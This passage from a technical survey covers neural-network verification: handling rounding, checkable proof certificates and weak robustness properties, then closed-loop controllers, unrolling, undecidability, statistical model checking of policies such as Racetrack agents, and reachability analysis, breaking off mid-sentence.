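A verifier can keep its bounds valid despite its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. On the three-digit computer, the input (1, 0.0052) gives z1 between 1.00 and 1.01, z2 between 0.994 and 0.995, and y between 1.99 and 2.01. This range contains both the true value, 2, and the computed value, 2.01. The method takes some extra computation and gives slightly wider bounds, which can no longer prove that y is at most 2 but can still prove that it is at most 2.5. DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding errors in a similar way, and PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound for floating-point arithmetic.

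Such bounds hold only for particular implementations of the network. A faster convolution algorithm or a chip that computes with fewer digits can invalidate them, and Jia and Rinard ask developers to state which implementations their guarantees cover. A solver that works with exact fractions would avoid rounding in the verifier, but it would probably be too slow on networks, and its proof would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offers exact arithmetic.

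They also describe a way to remove the errors from the network itself. If every activation is a multiple of some number s0 and every weight a multiple of s1, each exact product is a multiple of s0·s1, and so is any sum of such products. As long as the computed sum is off by less than half of s0·s1, rounding it to the nearest multiple gives the exact result on any machine. Binarized networks are the extreme case. However, one has to train the network under this restriction, and by 2020 researchers had done much less work on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

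### Proofs that another program can check

Verifying an entire modern verifier is unrealistic, but a verifier can output evidence for its answer that a much simpler program can check. For a counterexample, the evidence is the input itself. For the answer "holds", Marabou can produce a proof certificate based on Farkas's lemma, which guarantees that whenever a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution, some weighted sum of the equations makes the contradiction obvious.

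In the small network, suppose the verifier claims that y can never reach 2.5, and that it closed the same three cases as in the branch-and-bound example. The certificate for each case is a list of weights, one per equation. Adding up the weighted equations gives:

| Case | Sum of the equations | Smallest possible left side |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | y − a1 − a2 = 0 | 2.5 − 0 − 2 = 0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | y − 2·x1 = 0 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 |
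| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | y − x1 − x2 = 0 | 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5 |

In each row, the left side should be 0 but is at least 0.5. The checker has to add up the equations, compare two numbers, and confirm that the three cases cover everything. These checks don't depend on how the verifier found the weights or chose the splits.

The first row uses the bound a2 ≤ 2, which does not follow from linear equations alone. Proving this bound takes one step to show that z2 is at most 2 and another to conclude that ReLU(z2) is too. The certificate records such a step as a lemma with its own proof, and the checker needs a rule for each kind of step.

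The main drawback of certificates is their size. A certificate contains the verifier's whole search tree, however large, and the verifier stores every lemma it learns in case a later step needs it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that removes lemmas the proof doesn't need. Whenever the verifier closes a case, the algorithm traces the contradiction back to the bounds it used, then to the lemmas those bounds came from, and so on back to the start. In the small network, the verifier might also have learned that a1 ≤ 2, but none of the three rows uses this lemma, so it can be removed. A further step looks for lemmas that a proof used but could do without.

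The best version reduced the average size of proofs by 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark, and the time to check them by 30% to 88%. It made the verifier 7% to 20% slower. It also saves memory during the search by deleting lemmas.

A checked certificate would have exposed the false proofs from solvers that round their calculations. It does not show that the equations describe the deployed network, because they still assume real-number arithmetic. A verifier that misreads the network's file can also produce a valid proof about a different network. Certificates work only for verifiers that can produce them, as Zhou and colleagues point out, while a set of test cases works for any verifier. Kaulen and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP, but the 2026 competition still awarded points for "holds" answers submitted without a proof.

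### A correct proof of a poor property

A network that ignores its input and always advises "clear of conflict" is robust at every input and for every δ, so a proof of its robustness would be short and correct but worthless. Real networks are less extreme, but the value of a robustness proof still depends on how well the set of inputs it covers matches what a user means by "similar".

For images, a max-norm ball of any size is a poor match for the set of inputs a person would see as the same. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible image. So no classifier can be robust for δ = 0.5 at both a 3 and a 7, since the grey image would need two labels. But moving a digit sideways by one pixel, which makes no difference to a person, can turn pixels at the edge of a stroke from black to white, a change of 1. Any ball large enough to contain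 such a shifted digit therefore also contains the grey image.

Training for larger balls can reduce accuracy considerably. Ladner and colleagues report that, of two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and certified training, the one trained for δ = 2/255 classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly and the one trained for δ = 8/255 only 57.2%.

Several competition benchmarks try to describe similarity in a way that is closer to the application, and each has a gap of its own:

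- MetaRoom covers images from a camera that moves or turns slightly. The box runs from the lowest to the highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, so a proof includes every view along the way. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot's camera would shake far more than that.
- The benchmark of sheared digits puts a second network in front of the classifier, trained to produce slanted versions of an image. A proof then covers the versions that this second network can draw, and its value depends on how faithfully they represent real slant.
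- In safeNLP, one task is to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. The designers generated variants of each sentence, turned them into lists of 30 numbers with a language model, and drew the smallest box around the results. A proof covers all the variants they thought of. A new wording may fall outside the box, and the language model that produces the numbers is not part of the verified network.

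The output condition can also be too weak. In the object-detection benchmark, the network proposes 845 boxes for each picture, and the property holds if at least one still finds the right object with enough confidence. A car's detector could satisfy this property and also report a pedestrian who isn't there.

Tighter properties are usually harder to prove, so designers may be tempted to choose weaker ones that their tools can handle. A proof checker cannot detect a poorly chosen property, because the certificate covers only the property as given. Recognizing a poor property takes people who know the application, and often a surprising counterexample, as with φ2 for ACAS Xu. If the property includes equations for how an aircraft or a robot moves, as in the benchmark on safety certificates for controllers, someone also has to check those equations against the real machine.

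## Why verified single decisions do not make a verified system

A collision-avoidance network such as those of ACAS Xu runs many times during one encounter. Each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's next inputs. Engineers call this a closed loop. Katz and colleagues proved properties of single advisories, but whether the two aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of advisories, how well the aircraft follows them and what the other aircraft does.

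Fewer researchers have worked on this question than on single decisions. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) covers 18 papers, most of them from 2018 to early 2023, on testing or verifying networks that make sequences of decisions.

### The network as a policy

The standard model for repeated decisions under chance is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of

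- a set of states, one of which is the initial state,
- the actions available in each state, and
- for each state s and available action a, the probability T(s, a, s′) that the next state is s′.

These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. The MDP does not specify which action to take, so a policy π chooses an action π(s) in each state s. Applying the policy to the MDP gives the induced Markov chain, which moves from s to s′ with probability T(s, π(s), s′).

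A network can serve as the policy if it takes the variables that describe the state as inputs and outputs one score per action. The action with the highest score is chosen, but it may not be available. For example, "turn left" may score highest at a junction with no road to the left. One remedy is to filter out unavailable actions before choosing, but then the analysis covers the network and the filter together. To analyze the network alone, one can add a "stalled" state to the MDP and send the run there whenever the network picks an unavailable action.

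The new question is: with what probability does a run ever reach a bad state? Let P(s) be this probability for runs that start in s. It is 1 if s is bad and 0 if no bad state is reachable from s. For every other state,

P(s) = the sum over all s′ of T(s, π(s), s′)·P(s′).

If there are finitely many states, this is a system of linear equations with one unknown per state.

### A vehicle in front of a wall

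A vehicle is moving towards a wall, with two free cells between them. In each step it can brake or coast. Coasting moves it one cell forward. Braking stops it with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2, in which case it also moves one cell forward. If it moves forward when no free cell is left, it crashes.

A very small network can drive the vehicle by choosing the action with the higher score. Its input d is the number of free cells, the score for "coast" is d, and the score for "brake" is a constant. With a constant of 2.5, the network chooses "brake" at every step. With 1.5, it chooses "coast" when d is 2 and "brake" after that. Both networks satisfy the single-decision property "if no free cell is left, brake", because the score for "coast" is 0 when d is 0.

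For the network that brakes at once, the equations give

- P(0) = 0.2
- P(1) = 0.2·P(0) = 0.04
- P(2) = 0.2·P(1) = 0.008

The other network has the same P(0) and P(1), but its P(2) equals P(1), because coasting always leads to the next cell. It crashes with probability 0.04, five times as often. Two more policies complete the picture:

| 2 free cells | 1 free cell | No free cell | Property holds | Crash probability |
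|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake | brake | brake | yes | 0.008 |
| coast | brake | brake | yes | 0.04 |
| coast | coast | brake | yes | 0.2 |
| brake | brake | coast | no | 0.04 |

Any policy that satisfies the property crashes with probability at most 0.2. But the crash probabilities of such policies can still differ by a factor of 25, and the policy in the last row violates the property even though it is no more dangerous than the one in the second row.

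A stricter property, "brake in all three states", would allow only the safest policy. But writing that property requires already knowing the right action in each state, and here that knowledge came from calculating the crash probabilities. Requiring the vehicle to brake everywhere wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would never reach its destination.

### Where the difficulty comes from

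"Never crash", "reach the goal within 50 steps" and "reach the target and stay there" are conditions on whole runs. Verifiers express them in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A run can break such a condition even if no single decision in it is to blame. For example, when the second policy in the table crashes, it does so after coasting once with room to spare and then braking twice.

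The network's earlier outputs also help determine its later inputs. The first policy reaches the state with no free cell in 4% of runs and the second in 20%, although they behave identically there. In a closed loop, changing the network therefore changes the distribution of inputs over which any violation rate is measured, and test data collected with one policy can misrepresent the situations that another will produce. A wrong decision also does no harm in a state that no run reaches. If the brakes never failed, the last policy in the table would still violate the property, but it would never crash.

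Small risks add up over a long run. If each decision causes an accident with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the chance of making 1,000 decisions without an accident is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At ten decisions per second, even a risk of one in a million per decision leaves a 42% chance of a day without an accident. If the failures are not independent, the probability of at least one accident in 1,000 decisions, each with a risk of 0.001, could be anything from 0.001, if all the failures fall in the same runs, to 1.

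A yes-or-no answer also becomes less informative. Every policy in the table can crash, so a verifier that checks only whether a crash is possible gives the same result for all of them. Bacci and Parker, who study controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), point out that such controllers often have to work in uncertain or unpredictable environments, so stochastic models are needed both to train them and to reason about them. The relevant answer is the probability of a crash, ideally reported alongside the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. In the braking example that minimum is 0.008, so no network could meet a requirement of 0.001 without better brakes.

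For a finite MDP, computing this probability is routine as long as the states fit in a computer's memory. But the number of states is the product of the number of values each variable can take. A vehicle on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with 21 possible speeds in each direction, has 4.41 million states. Two such vehicles together have about 19 trillion. This growth, known as state-space explosion, also affects systems without neural networks, but a network makes it harder to avoid because it can in principle choose differently in every state, whereas a hand-written rule may treat large groups of states alike.

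Finally, the result depends on how accurate the model of the environment is. If braking fails with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, the crash probability of the safest policy rises from 0.008 to 0.027. A mistake about how failures are related causes a larger error. Suppose the road is icy in 20% of runs, and the brakes always fail on ice and always work elsewhere. A single braking attempt still fails with probability 0.2, so measurements of single attempts would match the original model. But the first two policies now both crash in 20% of runs, and braking early has no benefit. The MDP needs to include ice in its state to describe this road correctly.

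Verifying a single decision doesn't require a model of the environment, and neither do some methods for verifying policies. Mazouni and colleagues describe ProVe, a tool that computes what share of a policy's input space violates a property, without modeling how the environment behaves. Its result is therefore not the probability of an accident. Several of the other methods they review require someone to build a formal model of the environment.

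### Unrolling several steps into one network

One may object that a closed loop is not a new problem, because a verifier could treat the whole calculation behind three consecutive decisions as a single, deeper network.

In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) do this by chaining together n copies of the network and n copies of the environment's equations, so that the state after one step is the input to the next. If the environment is piecewise linear, the whole chain can be encoded as one mixed-integer program of the kind described earlier for single decisions. If the equations contain sines or other curves, they train a second network to approximate them. They prove that deciding whether the system can reach a given set of states after n steps is NP-complete, like the question for a single decision.

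The tool NSVerify analysed a network that applies a torque to a pendulum to keep it upright. It found a state in which the pendulum was leaning left and turning further left, and the network pushed it slightly further left. It proved that the mirror-image fault does not occur on the right. This asymmetry may point to biased training data. NSVerify can also return a run of several steps. In one such run, the network pushed in the correct direction twice, but two steps were too few to bring the pendulum close enough to upright. Unrolling can therefore prove properties of sequences of decisions and find counterexamples.

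The program's size grows in proportion to the number of steps. Each step of the pendulum adds about 1,214 constraints and 973 variables, 246 of which are either 0 or 1. The time to solve it grows much faster, because each of those 246 variables can double the number of cases. Checking whether the pendulum could still lean by more than a given angle took 0.06 seconds for one step and between 77 and 150 seconds for eight. One step represents a twentieth of a second, so the eight-step checks covered 0.4 seconds of motion.

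Better methods have moved this limit without removing it. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, compared three of them on a simulated moon lander in wind. The controller was a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations. The question was whether the lander's angle would stay below 6 degrees after a given number of steps. These are the times in seconds, with a limit of 10,000:

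| Steps | RNSVerify (2019) | Direct integer program | Integer program with bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 7 | timeout | 147.6 | 100.7 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

At five steps, the newest method is about 170 times faster than the oldest. But from four steps to ten, its running time still grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step. If that rate continued, 50 steps would take more than a century, though this is only a rough extrapolation.

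The jump in the last column, from 0.2 seconds to 50, occurs because bound propagation alone is enough for the first few steps and then fails. Hosseini and colleagues give a small example of the cause. A recurrent network with inputs x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 computes, in each step,

z_new = ReLU(ReLU(x2 − x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2) + z_old),

starting from z = 0. Because x2 − x1 is never larger than x1 + x2, the true value of z stays at 0 for ever. Interval arithmetic ignores this relation. It puts the first inner ReLU in [0, 1] and the second in [0, 2], so the upper bound on z rises by 1 in every step, to 1, 2, 3 and so on. The looseness that builds up from layer to layer in a deep network builds up here from step to step as well, and a run can have far more steps than any network has layers.

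Errors in the model of the environment build up too. Akintunde and colleagues warn that longer runs need a finer approximation. If the approximation is off by 0.001 at each step and the system doubles any existing error each time, the total error can be about 1 after ten steps.

Verification becomes harder still when the environment can respond in several ways. With two possible responses per step, 30 steps allow more than a billion runs. If the specification can include requirements about some or all of these runs, verification for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that this class of problems is larger than NP.

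### Runs without a time limit

Unrolling covers a fixed number of steps, but a requirement such as "never crash" has no time limit. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU network in a closed loop, whether the system ever reaches a given set of states. This holds even if the environment only returns the network's output as its next input.

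The proof makes the network act as a two-counter machine, a program with two counters that hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. Its instructions can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 (unless the counter is at 0), or jump to another line if a counter is 0. Such machines can carry out any computation, and it has long been known that no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they ever stop.

One step of the machine needs only a few ReLUs. Let p be the current line of the program and c a counter. The spike from the first section, with a width of 1, recognises line k:

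a = ReLU(p − k + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − k) + ReLU(p − k − 1)

This is 1 if p = k and 0 at every other whole number. An instruction on line k can then work as follows:

- c + a adds 1 to the counter.
- ReLU(c − a) subtracts 1 and never goes below 0.
- ReLU(a − c) is 1 only if the program is at line k and the counter is 0, which is the condition for the jump.

A network made of such parts computes the machine's next step from its current one, and the loop repeats this for as long as the machine runs. Deciding whether the system ever reaches the line "stop" therefore means deciding whether the program stops. Schilling and Zimmermann's construction needs only a single starting state and a network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. One hidden layer is enough if the network may have more inputs and outputs.

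They also show that unsafe systems can still be detected in a broad class of environments, which includes models of adaptive cruise control. One can check whether the system can reach a bad state in one step, then two, then three, and so on. This search eventually exposes any unsafe system, but it never ends if the system is safe, so the search alone does not prove safety.

Even a single call to a network with smooth activation functions raises open questions. *Verisig* (2018) translates a network into the kind of model engineers use for physical systems with several modes. It proves that reachability is decidable for networks with one hidden layer, but its proof for deeper networks depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement about exponentials.

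Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but many individual systems may still be easy to verify. The construction also relies on counters that can grow without limit. A system with finitely many states has no such counters, so verifying it is decidable in principle, though the number of states remains an obstacle.

Proving safety for unlimited time usually involves finding an invariant, a set of states that contains every initial state and that no step can leave. If the invariant contains no bad state, the system is always safe, and checking an invariant takes only one step of unrolling. Hosseini and colleagues searched for invariants for three networks that balance a pole on a moving cart, testing each network with four limits on the pole's angle. They proved in 5 to 12 seconds per limit that one network keeps the pole balanced indefinitely. Another failed all four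 tests, each within three seconds. For the third, two of the four searches ran out of time after 10,000 seconds.

### Chance in the unrolled network

The models in these experiments at most list what the environment might do, without assigning probabilities, so a proof covers every listed possibility, however unlikely. For the braking vehicle, no invariant can exclude a crash, because three failed attempts in a row are always possible.

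A yes-or-no verifier is more useful if it considers only a limited number of failures. For example, "the vehicle does not crash if at most two braking attempts fail" is true for the policy that brakes at once but not for the one that coasts first. Under the first policy, a crash therefore requires at least three failures, which gives the bound of 0.008 on its probability. This method becomes too pessimistic over long runs. About 20 of 100 attempts will fail, so the verifier would have to allow for at least 20 failures in the worst possible arrangement, such as 20 in a row.

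To get the crash probability itself, we can represent chance as extra inputs to the unrolled network. For each braking attempt, we draw a number r between 0 and 1 and let the brakes fail if r is below 0.2. The policy that brakes at once crashes only if r1, r2 and r3 are all below 0.2. These inputs form a cube of volume 0.008 inside the unit cube. The crash probability of the system is thus the violation rate of the unrolled network.

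The methods for single decisions therefore also apply to random environments if the number of steps is fixed. Asking for a probability makes the problem harder, as it does for a single decision, and repetition adds to the difficulty by adding inputs. If chance acts in every step, a run of 100 steps has at least 100 random inputs, while the fairness check of Boetius and colleagues already ran into difficulty at eight. Sampling avoids this problem because the number of samples it needs does not depend on the number of inputs.

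## Deep statistical model checking: estimating a system's risk by simulation

To estimate the crash probability of a closed loop by sampling, one simulates the system many times and counts the crashes. This is called statistical model checking, and engineers used it on random systems long before neural networks controlled any of them. Gros, Hermanns, Hoffmann, Klauck and Steinmetz applied it to networks in *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020) and later extended their experiments. Their method needs a Markov decision process that describes the task and a trained network that chooses the actions. One run goes like this:

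1. The simulator passes the variables of the current state to the network.
2. The network returns an action.
3. The simulator takes the probabilities that the model gives for this action and draws the next state at random.
4. The loop continues from the new state until the run settles the property, for instance because the vehicle has crashed or reached its goal.

If the network picks an unavailable action, the run ends in the "stalled" state. The simulator also stops any run after 10,000 steps, because a vehicle that drives in circles might never satisfy or violate the property.

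In each simulated run of the braking vehicle from the previous section, the policy brakes at every step, and the brakes fail whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.2.

| Run | Random numbers | Course of the run | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | stops with two free cells left | no |
| 2 | 0.11, 0.84 | fails once, then stops with one free cell left | no |
| 3 | 0.07, 0.15, 0.02 | fails three times | yes |

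These three runs give an estimate of 1/3, which is useless. Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 runs for an error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence. With that many runs, we can expect around 148 crashes and an estimate near the true value of 0.008. That is precise enough to distinguish this policy from the one that coasts first, which crashes with probability 0.04.

### Memory and network calls

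Calculating the crash probability exactly requires one equation for each state the system can reach. A simulator stores only the current state and a count of the results, and computes each next state from the model's rules as needed. Its memory use therefore stays about the same however many states the model has.

Like sampling for single decisions, this method only has to run the network, so the network's activation functions and depth affect only how long each call takes. In experiments by Gros and his co-authors, a call took 1 to 4 milliseconds.

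Simulation also includes the network's rounding errors, which most verifiers ignore. However, these are the errors of the program that runs the network during the test, and the deployed software may round differently. Gros and his co-authors, for example, used the statistical model checker modes, which rebuilds the network in its own code from a file of weights.

### The Racetrack experiments

The test problem, Racetrack, began as a pen-and-paper game. A vehicle has to drive across a grid from a starting line to a goal line without hitting a wall or leaving the grid. In each step, it can change its velocity by −1, 0 or 1 in each of the two directions, which gives nine actions, and then it moves by the new velocity. For example, a vehicle at (4, 7) with velocity (2, 0) that accelerates by (1, −1) moves to (7, 6). Each action has a 20% probability of failing, which imitates a slippery road.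 If the action in the example fails, the velocity stays the same and the vehicle moves to (6, 7).

The network has 15 inputs: the position and velocity (four numbers), the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal, and the sum of those two distances. It has two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs and nine outputs, one for each action.

Gros and his co-authors trained such networks by deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the total future reward of each action. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, and a crash lost between 20 and 50. They chose these numbers because training worked well with them. With a larger penalty the vehicle tended to stand still or drive in circles, and with a smaller one it tended to crash quickly. The training reward is therefore a poor substitute for the quantities a user cares about, so they directly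 estimated the probability that the vehicle ever crashes and the probability that it reaches the goal without crashing. The second is the stricter test, because a vehicle that stands still never crashes but also never reaches the goal.

They ran the analysis for each cell of the map, starting the vehicle there at rest, and coloured the cell by the result. The crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest of three maps, but above 0.5 over large areas of the other two. It generally rose with distance to the goal, and on the smallest map it was also fairly high in the left turn just before the goal.

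A high crash probability may be due to the road rather than the network. In a stress test, Gros and his co-authors made actions fail half the time and compared the network with the best possible policy, which they calculated with an exhaustive model checker. Even the best policy did not always reach the goal, but the network matched it only near the goal line and was clearly worse elsewhere, so much of the risk was avoidable.

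The maps also revealed faults that did not show up in the return, the usual measure of training progress. The return is the total reward per training episode, with later rewards counting for less. Between 70,000 and 90,000 episodes, the return on the large map rose slightly and reached its highest value. The probability of reaching the goal also rose overall, but in one area near the start it fell below 0.25. An engineer who chose the network with the highest return would therefore have chosen one with this fault.

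A ring-shaped map has a top and a bottom route to the goal. When every training episode began at the starting line, the agent found the bottom route first by chance, and training then left out the top of the map completely. Starting episodes at random places corrected this.

### How the effort grows

A tool can stop simulating once its confidence interval is narrow enough, and then the number of runs depends on how much the results vary. By the usual normal approximation, an error of 0.01 takes about 9,600 runs when half of them succeed, but only about 750 when 98% or 2% do. This explains why Gros and his co-authors found that half-trained networks took the most effort to analyse. Networks with little training crashed almost every time, and fully trained ones usually reached the goal, so both took little effort.

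For the same reason, analysing a network does not necessarily take more runs than analysing an ordinary program. A simple hand-written controller, which braked near walls and otherwise accelerated towards the goal, drove more riskily than the networks and took more runs to analyse.

The method was tested on larger models, made by replacing each cell of a 30-by-33-cell map with a square of up to 5 by 5 smaller cells. The largest had almost 150 million states. The time per starting cell grew only linearly with the size of the map, because the runs became longer but their number hardly changed.

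The total effort grew much faster, because a finer map also has more starting cells. The scaling study took 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years on a single processor. The runs are independent, so many computers can share the work.

The main disadvantage of simulation compared with an exhaustive solver is that it estimates the probability for only one starting state at a time. If the whole model fits in memory, the solver computes the probability for every state at once, including states in which the vehicle is already moving. The original map has 990 cells, so a heat map shows at most 990 of the model's many possible starting states. If someone knows how often the system starts in each state, however, the simulator can draw the starting state at random too, and a single series of runs then estimates the average risk.

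### Other models and simulators

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* originally came with software for specific networks. MoGym, a toolbox from 2022, can train and check a network on any MDP written in JANI, a standard file format for such models. Its developers tried it on four problems. Training failed on two, a model of elevators and a model of a communication protocol. They suspect that the way these models define actions caused the failures.

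On the other two problems, they checked the network after every 1,000 episodes. For Racetrack, the return was fairly steady late in training, but the probability of reaching the goal ranged from about 20% to nearly the optimum. The best network reached the goal in 97.3% of runs, compared with 99.99% for the best possible policy, so it failed well over a hundred times as often as necessary.

As Mazouni and colleagues point out, the method treats the network as a black box but still requires an executable formal model. Most environments in which researchers train networks are ordinary simulation programs without such a model. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for these environments. The tool works with any simulator that follows Gymnasium, a common programming interface with one function to start an episode and another to carry out a step.

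They tested it on eight environments, including a car in a valley, an Atari game and several simulated robots. In one, an agent must cross a grid to a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. It reached the goal in only 49% of episodes, although its collision probability rounded to 0.0. Episodes averaged 112 steps, and Gros and colleagues concluded that the agent often stood still until time ran out. An agent with this problem needs a different correction from one that keeps colliding.

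They also explain that training curves are unreliable because the agent takes some random actions to explore, its weights keep changing, and each point on the curve comes from few episodes. In several of their examples, the curve peaked at a different time from the agent's measured performance. In rarer cases, the curve was a good guide to performance.

Without a formal model, an exhaustive solver cannot compute the optimum, so nobody can tell from the 49% alone how much better an agent could do.

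### What the confidence level covers

The guarantee of "an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence" applies to each starting state separately, so about 30 estimates on a heat map with 600 cells could be off by more than 0.01. Extending the guarantee to all 600 cells together takes around 50,000 runs per cell by Hoeffding's inequality, 2.7 times as many as for a single state.

Choosing the best of many networks by their estimates causes a related error, because the winner may have had lucky runs. On MoGym's second problem, a car in a city with traffic lights, the best network had an estimated 86.57% probability of getting the car to its destination, although no policy can do better than 86.45%. The difference is well within the allowed error, but it shows why the selected network should be tested on new runs before anyone relies on its result.

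Many tools calculate approximate confidence intervals by treating the estimate as normally distributed, which works poorly for small probabilities. If no run ends in a collision, the normal formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, however many runs there were. PyDSMC used this formula for the collision probability above. It also offers the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is valid for every sample size and probability. After 1,000 runs without a collision, that interval would extend from 0 to about 0.0037.

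Gros and colleagues call an interval method sound if it contains the true value at least as often as the confidence level promises. PyDSMC uses approximate methods by default, but Gros and colleagues recommend the sound ones for safety-critical systems. In their experience, Clopper-Pearson needs about twice as many runs as the normal approximation.

Guaranteeing an average can take many more simulated episodes than guaranteeing a probability. In the Atari game Breakout, an agent scored 25.8 points on average over 10,000 episodes, but the sound interval ran from 24.8 to 37.5. The upper bound is so high because a perfect game is worth 864 points and the method could not rule out that about 1.4% of all episodes are perfect, which would add nearly 12 points to the average. Similarly, a few disasters could raise the average cost of accidents well above what the simulation has shown.

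These intervals don't account for errors in the model, which more runs cannot correct. Racetrack leaves out other traffic, changing weather and sensor errors, and its network receives the exact position and speed. A network that steers by camera would need another program to turn each state of the model into an image, which Gros and his co-authors left to future work. Simulation can in principle handle incomplete information. In PyDSMC's grid environment, for example, the simulator tracks the whole grid but shows the agent only part of it.

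### Simulating rare crashes

As with single decisions, supporting a claim that the crash rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a crash, but each run now contains many decisions. With 50 decisions per run and one millisecond per network call, the calls alone would take almost two days on one processor.

**Importance sampling** makes failures more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose we let the vehicle's brakes fail with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2. The policy that always brakes then crashes in 12.5% of runs. Three failures in a row are (0.5/0.2)³ = 15.625 times as likely as in reality, so each crash counts as only 1/15.625, or 0.064. The estimate is still right on average:

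0.125 × 0.064 = 0.008.

The results also vary less, so the same precision takes about 18 times fewer runs. But it can be hard to know which events to make more common. The choice is clear for this vehicle, because only brake failures can cause a crash. A network driving on a racetrack may crash because an action failed in one place or succeeded in another. Making the wrong events more common can leave the estimate less precise than one from plain simulation.

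**Importance splitting** leaves the probabilities unchanged and starts new runs from states closer to a crash. It applies the multilevel splitting from the section on quantitative analysis to time. Suppose a vehicle has ten free cells ahead and its policy always brakes. It crashes only if the brakes fail 11 times in a row, which has probability 0.2¹¹, or about one in 49 million. If we start 1,000 runs, about 200 of them move forward one cell. We then start 1,000 new runs from that cell, and so on. After 11 stages and 11,000 very short runs, we estimate the crash probability by multiplying the shares of runs that moved forward at each stage.

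Runs that start from the same cell diverge on their own, since each draws new random numbers. However, the simulator must be able to save a state and return to it, which Gymnasium's two basic functions don't support.

Splitting also needs a measure of how close a state is to a crash. The number of free cells works for the braking vehicle. On a racetrack, distance to the wall would be misleading, because a fast vehicle five cells away may be in more danger than a slow one next to the wall. Splitting can also miss a bad decision in an unusual state that looks safe by the measure used, just as it can miss a narrow spike in a single decision.

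The modes simulator includes methods for rare events. The published heat maps had an error of 0.01, so they provide no evidence of how well these methods work with network policies.

### Using the estimates during training

A map of weak spots is also useful for retraining. The project page, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, describes "evaluation stages", which interrupt training at regular intervals to estimate the network's performance from different starting states. Training can then concentrate on the regions with poor results, either by starting more episodes there or by giving experiences from episodes that began there more weight in updates, reusing them more often. In Racetrack tests from 2021, this significantly improved the networks' behaviour in critical situations that training for the best average tends to neglect.

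The original version works only if the possible starting states cover most of the state space. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction with a method called RARE, which saves states the vehicle passes through and later restarts training from them. RARE keeps a state if it is unlike those seen before, or if the network's predicted reward changes abruptly there, a sign that the prediction is poor.

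RARE also replaces raw performance with regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the current one. Suppose the network reaches the goal with probability 0.3 from state A and 0.6 from state B, while the best achievable probabilities are 0.35 and 0.95. A method that trains on the state with the worst performance would choose A, even though the network can improve by at most 0.05 there. RARE prioritises B because its regret is 0.35. The best achievable probabilities are usually unknown, so RARE uses the best result it has measured so far from similar states, or assumes 1 if it has measured none.

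On one Racetrack map with a long route to the goal, ordinary deep Q-learning produced a network that reached it with probability 0.5. Go-Explore, an earlier method that also restarts from saved states but doesn't measure performance there, achieved 0.65, and RARE achieved 0.74. With RARE, the vehicle still failed in about a quarter of runs, roughly half as often as with deep Q-learning. Scherer (2025), in a bachelor's thesis, notes that RARE had until then been tested only in discrete settings.

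Hartmanns and Klauck's *The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies* compares deep learning with two other ways to get a good policy from such a model, using an extended set of Racetrack problems. One samples many candidate policies and evaluates them by simulation, and the other calculates an optimal policy by exhaustive model checking.

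## Proving bounds on a system that contains a network

Simulation can estimate the risk of an accident in a closed loop, but an accident that never happened in the simulated runs may still be possible. A proof has to cover every possible run. It requires the rules of the environment, the network's weights, and bounds on the network's output over whole sets of states, which the methods for verifying single decisions supply.

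### Following the set of reachable states

Many controllers work by "sample and hold". At regular intervals, say every 0.1 seconds, a sensor measures the state and the network computes a command, which stays the same until the next measurement. Reachability analysis follows this process with sets instead of single states:

1. Start with the set of all possible initial states.
2. Bound the network's output over this set, as for a single decision.
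3. Bound where the physics can take the system before the next measurement, for every state in the set and every command within the bounds.
4. Use the result as the new set and return to step 2.

If no set along the way contains a bad state, the system is safe for the time covered.

Each set is slightly too large, and the next step starts from it. Suppose the physics rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step and the analysis stores each set as an upright box. A square becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond is √2 times as wide as the square. After ten steps, the box is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as wide as the original square, although the true set has not changed size.

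The analysis also loses precision if it forgets how the command depends on the state. Let x be the distance from a target, and let each step add the network's command u to x. The network computes

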